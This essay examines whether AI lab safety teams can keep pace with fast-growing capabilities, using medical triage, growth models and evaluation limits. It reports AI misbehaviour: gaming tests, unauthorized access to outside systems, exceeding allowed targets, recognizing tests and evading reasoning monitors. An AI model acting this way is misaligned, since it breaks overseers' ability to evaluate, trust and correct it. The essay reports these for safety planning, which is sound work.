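# Can AI safety teams keep pace with AI capabilities? Triage at frontier labs and what it means for safety planning

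## What safety teams do and what "triage mode" means

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and some of the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. A model that can help a bank's engineers find flaws in its software could also help a thief find them. Each lab therefore employs a safety team, meaning the staff who assess and reduce severe risks from its models. These staff usually work in several groups with different names. Anthropic, for example, has an alignment team, a Frontier Red Team that tests the limits of what models can do, and an interpretability team that studies how models work internally.

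*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, September 2026) reports that researchers told NPR the leading companies are concentrating on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems while safety lags. If they are right, safety teams cannot do everything their own companies' standards call for, and someone has to decide which dangers to leave unaddressed. Doctors call that kind of decision triage. How well the term fits a software company depends on what its safety teams do.

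### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to behave in a particular way. Much of the alignment work happens in this later stage. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. At Anthropic, researchers build the methods, practice environments and datasets that train the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest. A model that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend is misaligned, even if it isn't hostile. For example, it might delete a failing software test so that it can report success.

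The team also runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the team may test whether a person with little training could make a known pathogen with the model's help. It also looks for deception, sabotage or a habit of exceeding instructions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes how Anthropic tested an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for biological risk. Staff ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

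A model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers therefore examine versions without the safety training and try clever prompts, extra software tools and light retraining. If they try too little, they may report a dangerous model as safe.

How the lab responds to the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy covering which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. The most common dangers they cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known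 biological or chemical threat. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a lab that skips its own steps may also be breaking the law.

When a model nears a threshold, the team turns to safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from the model. Examples include filters that block requests about weapons, limits on who may use a given ability, and monitoring. Safeguards also include security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's filters. Safeguards need their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs founded, lists the usual methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025): the lab's own staff or hired outsiders attack the system, researchers get special access to it, and members of the public earn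 rewards for reporting weaknesses.

Monitoring begins before release, when a lab's employees start using the model, and continues for as long as anyone uses it. It also creates unplanned work. Anthropic's alignment researchers have published one investigation into unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use, and another into four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

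Someone then has to turn all of this into a risk report, the lab's published argument about how much risk its models pose and why. A risk report most closely resembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other industries have long written safety cases, and the Frontier Model Forum describes AI developers who are starting to borrow the form. These developers estimate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place by considering each control alone, the controls in combination, and the security of the systems around them. Such a document can be no better than the tests it relies on. If the team never ran an evaluation, the argument has a gap that outsiders will see only if the lab discloses it.

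Safety teams have to repeat most of these jobs for every important model. They rerun the evaluations because the new model can do more than the old one, redo the alignment training because it is a different model, attack the safeguards again, and write a new report. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes this cycle at Anthropic under a policy the company has since replaced. Staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than its predecessors. One sign was a fourfold improvement on risk-relevant tests, measured in effective computing power. If the model qualified, they worked out who might misuse it and how, ran the tests, tried to draw out hidden abilities, and forecast whether it would cross a threshold before the next round of testing.

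Other safety work isn't tied to a release date, such as interpretability and the search for alignment methods that will still work on models much more capable than today's. A post on Anthropic's alignment science blog sets out a tentative hypothesis about how to get an aligned model. The hypothesis has already shaped large parts of the company's safety research and the hiring for several teams, two of them new. The post calls for answers before models take over much of AI research, which it describes as plausible within a couple of years, because a model doing safety research could sabotage that research. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) why such research matters even when current models behave well. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

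Many of the same people do both the recurring work and the long-term research. The recurring work has to be finished by a launch date, so when a team is short-staffed, the research is easier to put off, and nobody outside will notice the delay for a year or two.

### Triage in medicine

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and people first applied it to farm produce. Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, distinguish it from two broader terms. Allocation is any distribution of resources, scarce or not. Rationing is distribution by some system when there is not enough for everyone. They set three conditions for triage. Care must be at least modestly scarce, a health worker must assess each patient (usually in a brief examination), and that worker must set priorities by an established plan rather than arbitrarily.

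Military surgeons developed triage, but they disagreed about whom to treat first. Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's Imperial Guard, wrote of the Russian campaign of 1812 that the dangerously wounded should come first, "without regard to rank or distinction". In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued that surgeons should put off treating both the lightly wounded and those who would probably die anyway, and concentrate on patients whom immediate treatment would probably save. A First World War manual went further, saying that when a hospital with 300 or 400 beds suddenly received a thousand cases, even an urgent patient might have to wait if the operation would take hours and the surgeons could save a dozen others in that time.

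Some triage rules did not put patients first. When the first penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, American military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhea before soldiers with infected wounds, because those with gonorrhea could return to duty sooner. The doctors were following an established rule that served the campaign. Even an orderly triage rule can serve someone other than the people at risk, which matters when the organization applying it also has a product to launch.

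Disaster medicine has since settled on a few standard groups. Iserson and Moskop give the World Medical Association's recommended version, which also includes people in psychological shock but has no separate tag for them.

| Tag | Category | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Immediate | Patients whom doctors can save but whose lives are in immediate danger |
| Yellow | Delayed | Patients who need urgent care but are not in immediate danger |
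| Green | Minimal | Patients who need only minor treatment |
| Black | Expectant | Patients whose condition exceeds the resources available |

The black tag is the hard category, covering both people whom nobody could save in that place and at that time and complex surgical cases that force a doctor to choose between one patient and others. Moskop and Iserson (2007) explain in *Triage in Medicine, Part II* that this choice can mean denying care to someone doctors could have saved, because the same effort will save several other people. The usual justification is utilitarian, the greatest good for the greatest number. It holds only if the person sorting can judge with fair accuracy who will live, who will die and what resources each treatment will use.

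An expectant patient may still get treatment later. U.S. Marine Corps training material tells medics not to abandon these patients, to keep them comfortable, and to sort them again after treating the immediate and delayed cases. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield*, a review of the research, also says the status can change with supplies, evacuation routes and the fighting, but notes that the category has no standard definition.

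This suggests another condition for triage, which is that the surge will end. Iserson and Moskop do not list it, but their account of different settings supports it. In a local disaster, supplies are scarce at first and later become plentiful, and staff use the expectant category at least until help arrives. After widespread destruction with no relief in sight, they expect only minimal, sporadic treatment and no triage method. If the surge does not end, patients with a black tag are never treated, rather than treated later. So triage makes sense when demand exceeds capacity, the surge will end, and those doing the sorting have a known rule.

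### Triage mode at a frontier lab

"Triage mode" has no settled meaning in AI safety, and a limited search of published work did not find who coined it. A useful definition should apply to some teams and not others. One workable definition is that a safety team is in triage mode when it knowingly leaves some serious risks unassessed or untreated because it lacks capacity. Capacity includes staff, time, computing power and working methods, since a team can have plenty of people but lack a test for what they need to know.

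Every team does some tasks before others, but that alone does not put it in triage mode. In an ordinary emergency department, the nurse sorts patients all day, yet everyone who waits will see a doctor. A safety team that runs its cyber tests in March and its biology tests in April is doing the same if it finishes both before anyone is exposed to the risk. Iserson and Moskop would still call the nurse's sorting triage, but triage mode is a narrower idea that corresponds to a disaster in which black tags are in use.

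Accepting a risk after assessment is different again, because the team has done the tests and the lab has judged the remaining danger small enough or the benefit large enough. The lab would make the same decision with twice the staff. The distinction is less clear when the assessment is thin. If testers know they spent two days on a question that needed two months, calling the risk "accepted" hides the fact that they never properly assessed it.

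Triage is hard to distinguish from cutting corners. A lab cuts corners when it skips work it could have done, to save money or meet a launch date, whereas a team in triage mode could not have done the work with the resources it had. But the company sets the team's budget, computing power and launch date, so "we lacked the capacity" may be true of the team and still be a poor excuse for the company. It helps to ask whether more time would have let the team finish, and whether the team followed a rule it had written beforehand or simply dropped the most inconvenient work.

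Suppose a team postpones a routine check on the quality of a model's legal advice in Portuguese to finish its biological-weapons tests. The team is not in triage mode, because it has left no serious risk unaddressed. It would be in triage mode if the postponed check also served as an early warning of a more serious problem, because it would then have put off work on that problem too.

Suppose a team has six weeks before a launch. It completes the biology and cyber tests but runs out of time to test whether the model would sabotage safety research, a risk everyone on the team considers serious. The company releases the model on schedule. That team is in triage mode, whether or not the company acted well. The team prioritized honestly within its deadline, but if four more weeks would have been enough, the company was also cutting corners, because it could have delayed the launch.

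In the last case, a lab withholds a model because the team cannot assess it. If nobody runs the model, the team is not in triage mode, even though the assessment remains undone, because it has dealt with the danger by preventing exposure. The only remaining risk is theft. Many labs have written policies that provide for something like this. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. If the lab keeps the model from the public but lets its own engineers use it, the model can still damage the lab's systems or corrupt its research, and a team that has not assessed those dangers is in triage mode with respect to them.

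The companies are already debating something close to this last case. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes an Axios report of November 24, 2026 that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. According to that report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their most capable internal models can be safely released. The debates are partly about whether to keep future models for internal use only and partly about whether to train new ones at all.

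### Where the medical comparison fails

A frontier lab controls much of its safety team's workload, because it chooses when to start training a larger model, when to let its staff use it and when to sell it. Each of these decisions gives the team more work. A field surgeon has no such control over how many wounded arrive, so a surgeon who leaves a savable patient to die can say that someone else caused the shortage. A lab that leaves safety work undone would first have to explain why it kept adding to that work.

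Labs can reply, with some force, that each controls only the models it builds. If one company holds back, its rivals may not, and the world may face the same dangers from models built by people who care less about safety. That may be a good reason for a lab to keep going, but the argument needs evidence about competitors, which the medical comparison does not supply.

The comparison is weaker in other ways too. A medic looks at every casualty before tagging them, whereas a team that leaves a risk unassessed has to guess how serious it is to decide that it can wait. New models keep coming, each more capable than the last, so safety teams may never get the lull in which a medic would return to the black-tagged casualties. The moral position also differs. Moskop and Iserson raise an old objection to utilitarian triage: if doctors may let one patient die to save several, it might seem that they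 may also kill a healthy person for the organs. Most people see a large difference between failing to rescue someone and harming them. A lab that releases a model with a serious risk unassessed created the hazard, earns money from it and exposes people who never agreed to the risk, so it is closer to doing harm than a doctor who leaves a patient untreated during triage.

Even so, "triage" is still a useful word for the safety team's situation, as distinct from the company's. An evaluator who has six weeks to do ten weeks of work has to choose what to prioritize, whoever caused the shortage of time.

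### The argument

People who think labs have reached this point, or soon will, rely on the following chain of claims, which they seldom state in full.

1. **Capabilities grow fast.** *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes the growth as exponential, with a possible recent upward bend as labs begin to use AI to speed up the development of AI.

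2. **Assessment lags behind them.** Many models now score so high on routine cyber tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that labs and outside evaluators struggle to measure what they can do. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions tests run with a fraction of the computing power that models get in real use.

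3. **Mitigation lags too.** Alignment and safeguards may improve and still fall short, if the stakes rise faster. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* takes this view: more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the greater harm they could do.

4. **Labs cannot raise safety capacity in time.** Hiring, computing power, better methods and AI assistance will not close the gap before the next models arrive.

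5. **So a lab must triage or slow down.** It can leave some serious risks unassessed or untreated, or it can limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work has time to catch up.

Either the second or the third claim could be true without the other. A lab might measure a danger precisely but have no remedy for it, or have good safeguards but no reliable way to tell whether it needs them. A lag in either measurement or safeguards would be enough to create a shortage. The conclusion depends most on the fourth claim, because a lab that could double its safety capacity whenever it needed to would face neither of its choices. It is also the claim that AI could make false, if models learn to do safety research well enough to trust. The "must" in the conclusion applies only to a lab that intends to keep to its own standards, since other labs can release their models without sorting the risks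 at all.

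## What keeping pace would require

A lab's safety backlog is the safety work its own standards call for but nobody has done. A safety team keeps pace if it works fast enough to keep the backlog from growing as models improve. Whether it can do so depends on how quickly models improve, how much safety work each improvement adds, and how quickly the team can expand. Researchers have good data on the speed of improvement but almost none on how much safety work it creates.

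### How fast capability is growing

AI capabilities are usually measured by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with slightly more than threefold at the older one.

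To measure a horizon, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

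The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster.

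Time horizons have become harder to measure because models now pass most of the tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and METR's older set contained few that were long enough. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis then visibly change the estimates. When METR fixed one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

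The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too, but the reanalysis could not test for this bias.

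Rapid growth on these tasks may not extend to other work. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the recent speed-up appears mainly in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in both fields because labs can check answers automatically.

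In September 2026, one extrapolation of METR's trend gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. Some of the gap may come from workplace tasks that were impossible to begin with, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means a model can replace a researcher for three days. It is less reassuring to a team testing whether a model can break into a computer system, because that task has a clear goal and an automatic check, much like METR's tasks.

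Anthropic's figures on its own work also show rapid change. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, the company said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar measure for research. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree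 of automation. No category of work was fully autonomous. The 26% is a rough estimate because Claude did the grading, but grading error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could shrink further. METR examined this possibility in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

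### When forecasts are too slow

Hiring an expert or building a new test takes months, so a safety team has to plan for models that don't exist yet. Most recent forecasts would have misled a team doing this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

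Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

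Todd blames part of the error on often guessing halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last. Forecasters who have since corrected for this may be doing better. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March Cotra thought this was much too low, but it is close to METR's November figure of 27 hours. The tasks have changed, however, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Forecasters also got some things right, such as the absence of large effects on employment and economic output so far.

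For a safety team, underestimating AI progress does more harm than overestimating it. If models improve more slowly than expected, the team builds some tests and spends money earlier than it needed to, but if they improve faster, a model can be released to the public before anyone has built the test for it. A team that had used Todd's forecast to schedule a harder mathematics test for 2030 would have needed the test more than three years earlier.

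### A simple model of the race

Suppose capability doubles every T months. Suppose also that the safety work a lab needs grows as capability to the power e, and that the team's capacity to do it doubles every S months. If the team can do all the work at the start, then after t months:

required work = 2^(e × t/T)

capacity = 2^(t/S)

Capacity stays at or above required work only if S is at most T/e. The exponent e describes how strongly required work responds to capability. Doubling capability doubles the work if e is 1, adds about 41% if e is 0.5, and adds nothing if e is 0.

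The table uses METR's 3.6 months for T. The other numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any lab's situation.

| e | Growth in required work over a year | Slowest doubling of capacity that keeps pace | Share of work done after a year if capacity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 12 months | All of it |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 7.2 months | 63% |
| 1 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 20% |
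| 1.5 | 32 times | 2.4 months | 6% |

Doubling a specialist team every year would be fast growth for most organizations. In this model, it is just enough if e is 0.3, but if e is 1, the team does only a fifth of the work by the end of the year. Even a team that starts with twice the capacity it needs and doubles every year falls behind after about five months if e is 1.

A lab that plans on the old seven-month doubling time expects capability to grow 3.3-fold in a year. Under the model, if capability grows tenfold instead and e is 1, a team expanded to match the forecast could do only a third of the work. If AI-assisted research halved T to 1.8 months, a team with an e of 0.3 would have to double its capacity every six months rather than every year.

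### What the exponent might be

Nobody has measured e, and there may be no single number to measure. Time horizons measure the length of tasks rather than their danger, so a model whose horizon on software projects doubles may be no more use to someone trying to make a pathogen. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, so a claim that it grows exponentially depends on the measure used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a case of this in METR's own data, where moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in ability, they probably don't create equal amounts of safety work either.

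There are good reasons to think e is low. A team can build some tools once and use them on many models, such as the software that runs its tests or a filter that blocks requests about weapons. Other work depends on how many models the lab launches, and that number does not grow tenfold each year. Some dangerous abilities also grow more slowly than the headline figure. One is the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, which would make a model's plans harder to monitor. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon for such reasoning at about three minutes for models like GPT-5.5, with a doubling time of roughly a year. A team concerned only with this ability could grow much more slowly and still keep pace.

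The first argument for a high e is that longer tasks take more work to test. Timing people on a task takes as long as the task does, so that part of the work grows in direct proportion to the horizon, which amounts to an e of 1. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A safety team doesn't need human times for every test, but it does need tasks hard enough to show what a model cannot do.

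More capable models also do more work that needs oversight. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest priority go to human reviewers. This automation keeps the human workload small, which supports a low e, but only if the software picks the transcripts that most need human review. Teams may be able to extend this approach by having AI do more of the safety research.

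Different parts of the work probably have different exponents, and over time the fastest-growing part makes up most of the total. Suppose that 90% of a team's work does not grow and the other 10% has an e of 1. After a year the total has not quite doubled, so a team that doubles its capacity each year has a little to spare, and its managers might conclude that e is below 0.3. After a second year the total is about 11 times the original amount, but the team's capacity has only quadrupled, so it can do little more than a third of the work. These numbers are also illustrations, but they show why keeping up for one year is weak evidence that a team will keep up the next year.

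Some risks increase suddenly. While a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab only needs to keep checking that this is still true. Once the model can, the lab needs filters, stronger security and evidence that both work. The ability behind such a jump may also build up unnoticed. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes successive generations of models trying to write the code for one experiment. Each got further than the last but still failed to reproduce the whole experiment, so a pass-or-fail test would have recorded no progress. A safety team needs spare capacity when such a jump happens, even if it keeps pace on average over the year.

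### Why delays come before the shortage

A team can also run late while it still has enough capacity for all its work. Suppose it can complete 10 safety reviews a month, one at a time, and that requests arrive at random and vary in length. Queueing theory gives the average time from request to completion, in months, as:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 8 arrivals a month, the average is half a month. At 9.5 it is two months, even though each review still takes about three days of work. At 10 the formula no longer applies because the queue grows without limit.

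The delay comes from uneven demand. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of requests, and they cannot save the unused time for later. When several requests arrive together, or one review runs long, later requests have to wait. A team with slack soon catches up, but one that is busy 95% of the time may still be working through the queue when the next rush begins.

Unlike the team in this example, real safety teams usually know launch dates in advance, which helps, although launches can bunch together when companies compete. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue this close to capacity can take years to reach, so a team whose workload was rising would not see the full two-month delay at once. But with an e of 0.3 and no added capacity, arrivals would rise from 8 to 9.5 a month in only about three months. If the launch date then stays fixed, the team has to leave some reviews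 unfinished. If any of those covers a serious risk, the team is in triage mode even though its average capacity still exceeds its average workload.

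## Whether tests still show how dangerous a model is

A safety team can finish every evaluation before a launch and still not know whether the model is dangerous, because the evaluations may no longer measure what the team needs to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), which Bengio chaired with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. How much this weakens a lab's tests depends on what the lab is trying to prove.

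### Two arguments for releasing a model

A lab can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. Or it can concede that the model might have that capability, and argue that safeguards and the model's own good behavior will prevent harm.

It is easier to test whether a model is unable to do something dangerous. To show that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a team picks the steps a novice would struggle with, gives the model every advantage and checks that it still fails. The team doesn't need to know who might misuse the model or how it would behave unobserved. A few dozen well-chosen tasks may be enough, since a model that cannot help with one essential step cannot help the novice finish the whole process. The main mistakes are giving the model too little help and not noticing that it is failing on purpose.

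An argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards and good behavior has to cover everything that users and the model might do after release, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. An attacker can try to get past a filter thousands of times and only has to succeed once. Even a model that behaved well in a thousand tests can behave badly in a situation unlike any of them.

Testers usually make inability tests somewhat easier than the dangerous task itself. If the model fails, they can be fairly confident that it could not do the real task either. If it passes, it may be dangerous or only good at the easier version. The lab then has to write harder tests or rely on safeguards and the model's good behavior, which are more difficult to prove than inability.

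### When models pass the tests

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on what the model could do, but the results did not provide one. METR found that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that all the public models it had evaluated failed, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

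METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that reading. This reasoning is sensible but depends on progress staying smooth. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument that abilities and behavior could change suddenly as models get larger.

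Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. This has happened to some cybersecurity tests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%, so ExploitGym can still measure improvement.

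A model may also score well on old flaws because its training data discussed them. OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. That solves the problem for one model, but the next model's training data may include those flaws too, so the team has to keep rebuilding the test.

Astra has saturated ExploitBench, so OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is unable to exploit known flaws of the kind in that test. The case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards and behavior instead.

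### Models that recognize a test

Tests of behavior have a different weakness, which is that a model may recognize them. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it and would prefer that they be honest about it. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its good behavior is little evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

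The trade outlet Forkast reports a 2026 measurement by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model ran at high reasoning effort. A simple calculation helps to show how serious that is. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate f when it believes a situation is real, and never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, then:

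observed rate of misbehavior = (1 − a) × f

If a model recognizes 41.1% of tests as tests (a = 41.1%), its true rate of misconduct is 1.7 times the observed rate, which a careful team could allow for. At 99%, the true rate is 100 times the observed one. Testers usually estimate a from the model's written reasoning, so the real share is higher if the model sometimes recognizes a test without writing that down. The most serious scenarios may also be the easiest to recognize, because testers have to stage them. If so, an average across all tests would understate the risk of the worst misconduct.

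OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra says the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and safety testing, also found that it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A similar score is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

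A model may also think about how it will be graded or rewarded without asking whether the situation is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "verbalized metagaming" when it appears in the model's written reasoning. Testers can catch it only if that reasoning is candid. Training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself can teach a model to write what graders like. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, lists exposure of models' reasoning to such pressure among Anthropic's disclosures.

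### Tasks that are hard to score

Some tests fail because nobody can score them quickly enough. Even a long task can be quick to score if the result is easy to check. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with Epoch AI in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can now complete versions that would take people weeks, and testers can check the copy by comparing its output with the original's. A research report is harder to score because testers have no correct version to compare it with.

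METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September relied less on its own testing than the Mythos 5 evaluation had. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. An outsider who relies on a developer's information can catch a bad argument more easily than a wrong number. METR also had 10 business days to run a small number of tests itself. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes it up. This is closer to real research than most coding problems are, but assessing the results takes judgment. METR wrote the first draft of its summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit it in between.

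### Results that do not carry over to real use

OpenAI built another evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

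That is a large improvement, but OpenAI qualified it in a September 9 update to the system card. The company clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training and how this one relates to training. It also wrote that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A lab that learns from an incident will naturally train the next model to avoid repeating it. A test modeled on that incident then shows whether that training worked, but it provides much less information about new kinds of failure.

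A model with a perfect test score can still fail on rare occasions. If it passes 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean about 10,000 failures over a million similar tasks. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is the assumption most in doubt.

Anthropic's experience suggests that mild test results can precede serious incidents. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the company identified two recurring faults: the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. The earlier tests had detected these tendencies but had not shown how severe they could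 become.

### What Anthropic claimed in August 2026

Anthropic's August report is the most thorough recent attempt to judge risk from evidence like this. It is 186 pages long and covers the period to July 15, including an internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". However, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about the report, notes that the company was less sure of this second rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

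According to a news article on the trading site Webull, Anthropic said it chose the higher misalignment rating as a precaution because of uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, and that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low". The increase did not come from a new calculation. It is responsible for a lab to allow for doubts about its own method, but doing so makes the rating depend partly on how anxious the assessors feel.

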